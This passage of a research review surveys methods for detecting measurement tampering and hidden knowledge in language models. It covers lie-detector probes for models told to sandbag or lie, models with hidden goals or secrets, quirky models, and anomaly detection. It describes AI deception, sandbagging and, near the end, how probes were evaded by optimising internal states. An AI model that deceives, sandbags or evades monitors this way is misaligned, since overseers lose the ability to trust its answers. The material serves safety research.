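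ACE scored within 0.01 of the evidence-of-tampering probe on the diamond dataset, without using any measurements from the untrusted part. It could therefore be useful against an agent whose tampering never partly fails. On the stories, it scored below the probe but well above the baselines. However, it needs a guess about how often the two rules disagree, and the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

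Daniels and colleagues reran the evidence-of-tampering probe and got scores of 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories. They give the published averages as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the difference comes from random starting weights and the order of the data. If so, chance differences between training runs can affect the score as much as the choice of method does.

### Answers as faked measurements

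Most work since then has studied language models that lie or sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In these studies, the model's answer corresponds to the faked measurement, and the model's knowledge corresponds to the hidden fact.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows a method from police work, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The model receives a multiple-choice question, and x is its internal state at the last token of an option. Dingeto first computes a direction from questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

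w = average of [ x(correct option) − average x(wrong options) ]

For a new question, the method takes the option with the largest x · w as the one the model "recognises". Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers on purpose. The method identified the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70–0.87, compared with 0.28–0.40 on questions the models could not answer, where chance is 0.25.

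A simpler probe scored 0.985, but only because it detected which answer the model was about to give. In a control experiment, Dingeto separated that answer from the model's belief, and the probe's score fell to chance. The recognition method passed the same test. Adding the direction w to gemma-2-9b's internal state at a wrong option made the model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the model does use this information.

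The next table covers three models with hidden abilities. Each score measures how well questions the model can answer but gets wrong can be separated from questions it can't answer.

| Model | Internal signal | Behaviour alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly only after a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Answers correctly only after a password | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Altered by "circuit-breaking", which disrupts the internal states behind certain outputs | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

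Internal states helped, but on the last two models an observer who saw only the model's behaviour did nearly as well or slightly better.

Dingeto also tested models after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Recognition fell to the same level as for questions whose answers the model had never known. The method can therefore help distinguish knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it doesn't report. It can't do so conclusively, because other researchers have restored much "unlearned" knowledge with a little further training.

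### Probes outside their training cases

A general deception probe has a harder task because it must recognise kinds of lie absent from its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on such cases, and they scored only 0.57–0.72. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of honest answers, they caught 2–8% of the deceptive ones. Among 1,000 answers of which 50 are lies, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms and catch one to four lies.

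Results are better when researchers fit a probe to the model they are investigating. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used eight models with hidden goals and compared their lies about those goals with honest answers about other goals. After each answer, the model was asked "Did you respond truthfully?", and the detectors read its internal state at that point. The median score was 0.91 for the main probe and 0.94 for an "activation oracle", a language model that answers questions about another model's internal states. The models' own reports of whether they had been truthful also scored 0.91, so the probe had no advantage over asking the model. On a model that sandbagged in mathematics, four types of probe scored only 0.60–0.64.

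A false answer is also hard to identify as a lie, because the model might believe it. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses 13 models that reason openly about a hidden behaviour, such as dodging requests for meat recipes, before they answer, and then deny it when asked. The written reasoning is separate evidence that the model knows what it denies. The experimenters excluded another model because it would not lie consistently, which makes the remaining set convenient for training detectors but less like a model that lies only occasionally.

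### Unusual mechanisms

Researchers have also trained "quirky" models that answer wrongly only in certain contexts, such as when a particular name appears in the prompt. Alex Mallen and colleagues found that they could read the correct answer from these models' internal states even when the output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) uses 1,200 factual questions with quirky models and counts false alarms as well as correct detections. Counting false alarms matters because a method that reported hidden knowledge in every case would detect all the real cases without distinguishing them from the rest.

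Quirky models can also be used to test mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's idea of flagging familiar outputs that a network produces for unusual reasons. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on internal states from ordinary contexts to flag new cases that looked substantially different. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but not yet for high-stakes ones. Detection is difficult partly because harmless new situations can also produce unusual internal states.

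### Models with a secret

In other experiments, researchers have to find out what the model is hiding without a list of possible answers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. Methods that used only the model's outputs and methods that examined its internal states both recovered the word.

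A second study by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used three families of models that act on a secret but deny knowing it. Models in one family write replies that suit a female user but deny knowing the user's gender. To compare techniques for uncovering the secret, the researchers gave each technique's results to another language model, which had to guess it. The techniques that did best across all three families needed no access to internal states. The researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model continue, which often led it to reveal what it would deny if asked directly.

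This is encouraging for audits, but these models were trained to deny a secret in conversation, and they may not keep denying it when they continue a reply that someone else has begun. A secret that shapes many replies also gives an auditor many chances to notice it, whereas a diamond behind a cover doesn't affect a predictor's outputs in this way.

A model may also fail to report something without hiding it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly changed a word in a model's answer while the model was still writing it. All 19 models gave lower probability to the text after the change, but almost none reported any tampering. Those that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, and larger models were not clearly better at noticing the change. This drop in probability is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because an out-of-place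 word makes the text that follows harder to predict even if nothing in the model represents the idea that someone changed it.

### When nobody has the answers

The researchers designed all these experiments so that the network would have the hidden knowledge. Roger and colleagues looked for tasks in which a network trained on the true outcomes could succeed, and in which predicting the measurements seemed to require working out the outcome. The Python programs also show every action in full, so the network can work out from the text where the diamond is. Success in such a test shows that a method can recover knowledge that is present in a readable form, but not how often a real predictor has such knowledge.

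Roger and colleagues also used the true outcomes to choose which techniques to present in the main part of their paper, though not to tune them. The evidence-of-tampering probe was the best choice on three datasets and worse than the simple baselines on the fourth. An owner who can't check any outcomes would not know whether the probe was the best choice or worse than the baselines. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up from the same team, treats this difficulty as part of the wider problem of training capable models with labels from less capable supervisors.

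None of the fakes in the benchmark came from an agent trying to escape detection. Dingeto describes work by Bailey and colleagues, who optimised a model's internal states to get past probes. The probes then failed to detect the harmful behaviour, which continued. Training an agent against a tampering detector could have the same effect, because the training rewards tampering that the detector misses.

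Records of AI agents doing realistic work are a partial remedy. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models on software and research tasks, and includes both problem behaviour that arose naturally and behaviour that METR prompted. It is a more realistic test for monitors than invented programs. But someone has to recognise a problem to label it, so tampering that fools every reviewer would be labelled an honest success.

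Better measurements would help where they exist. In a review posted with the team's summary of its work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a researcher who had used the datasets doubted that reliable and redundant measurements are possible for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. They are possible for vaults. The owner could keep a scale's readings out of the training data and use the scale to check randomly chosen vaults that the detector had passed. If 60 such vaults all contained their diamonds, the owner could be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty of the passed vaults was empty. This assumes that no thief had left another object on the scale to replace the diamond's weight.
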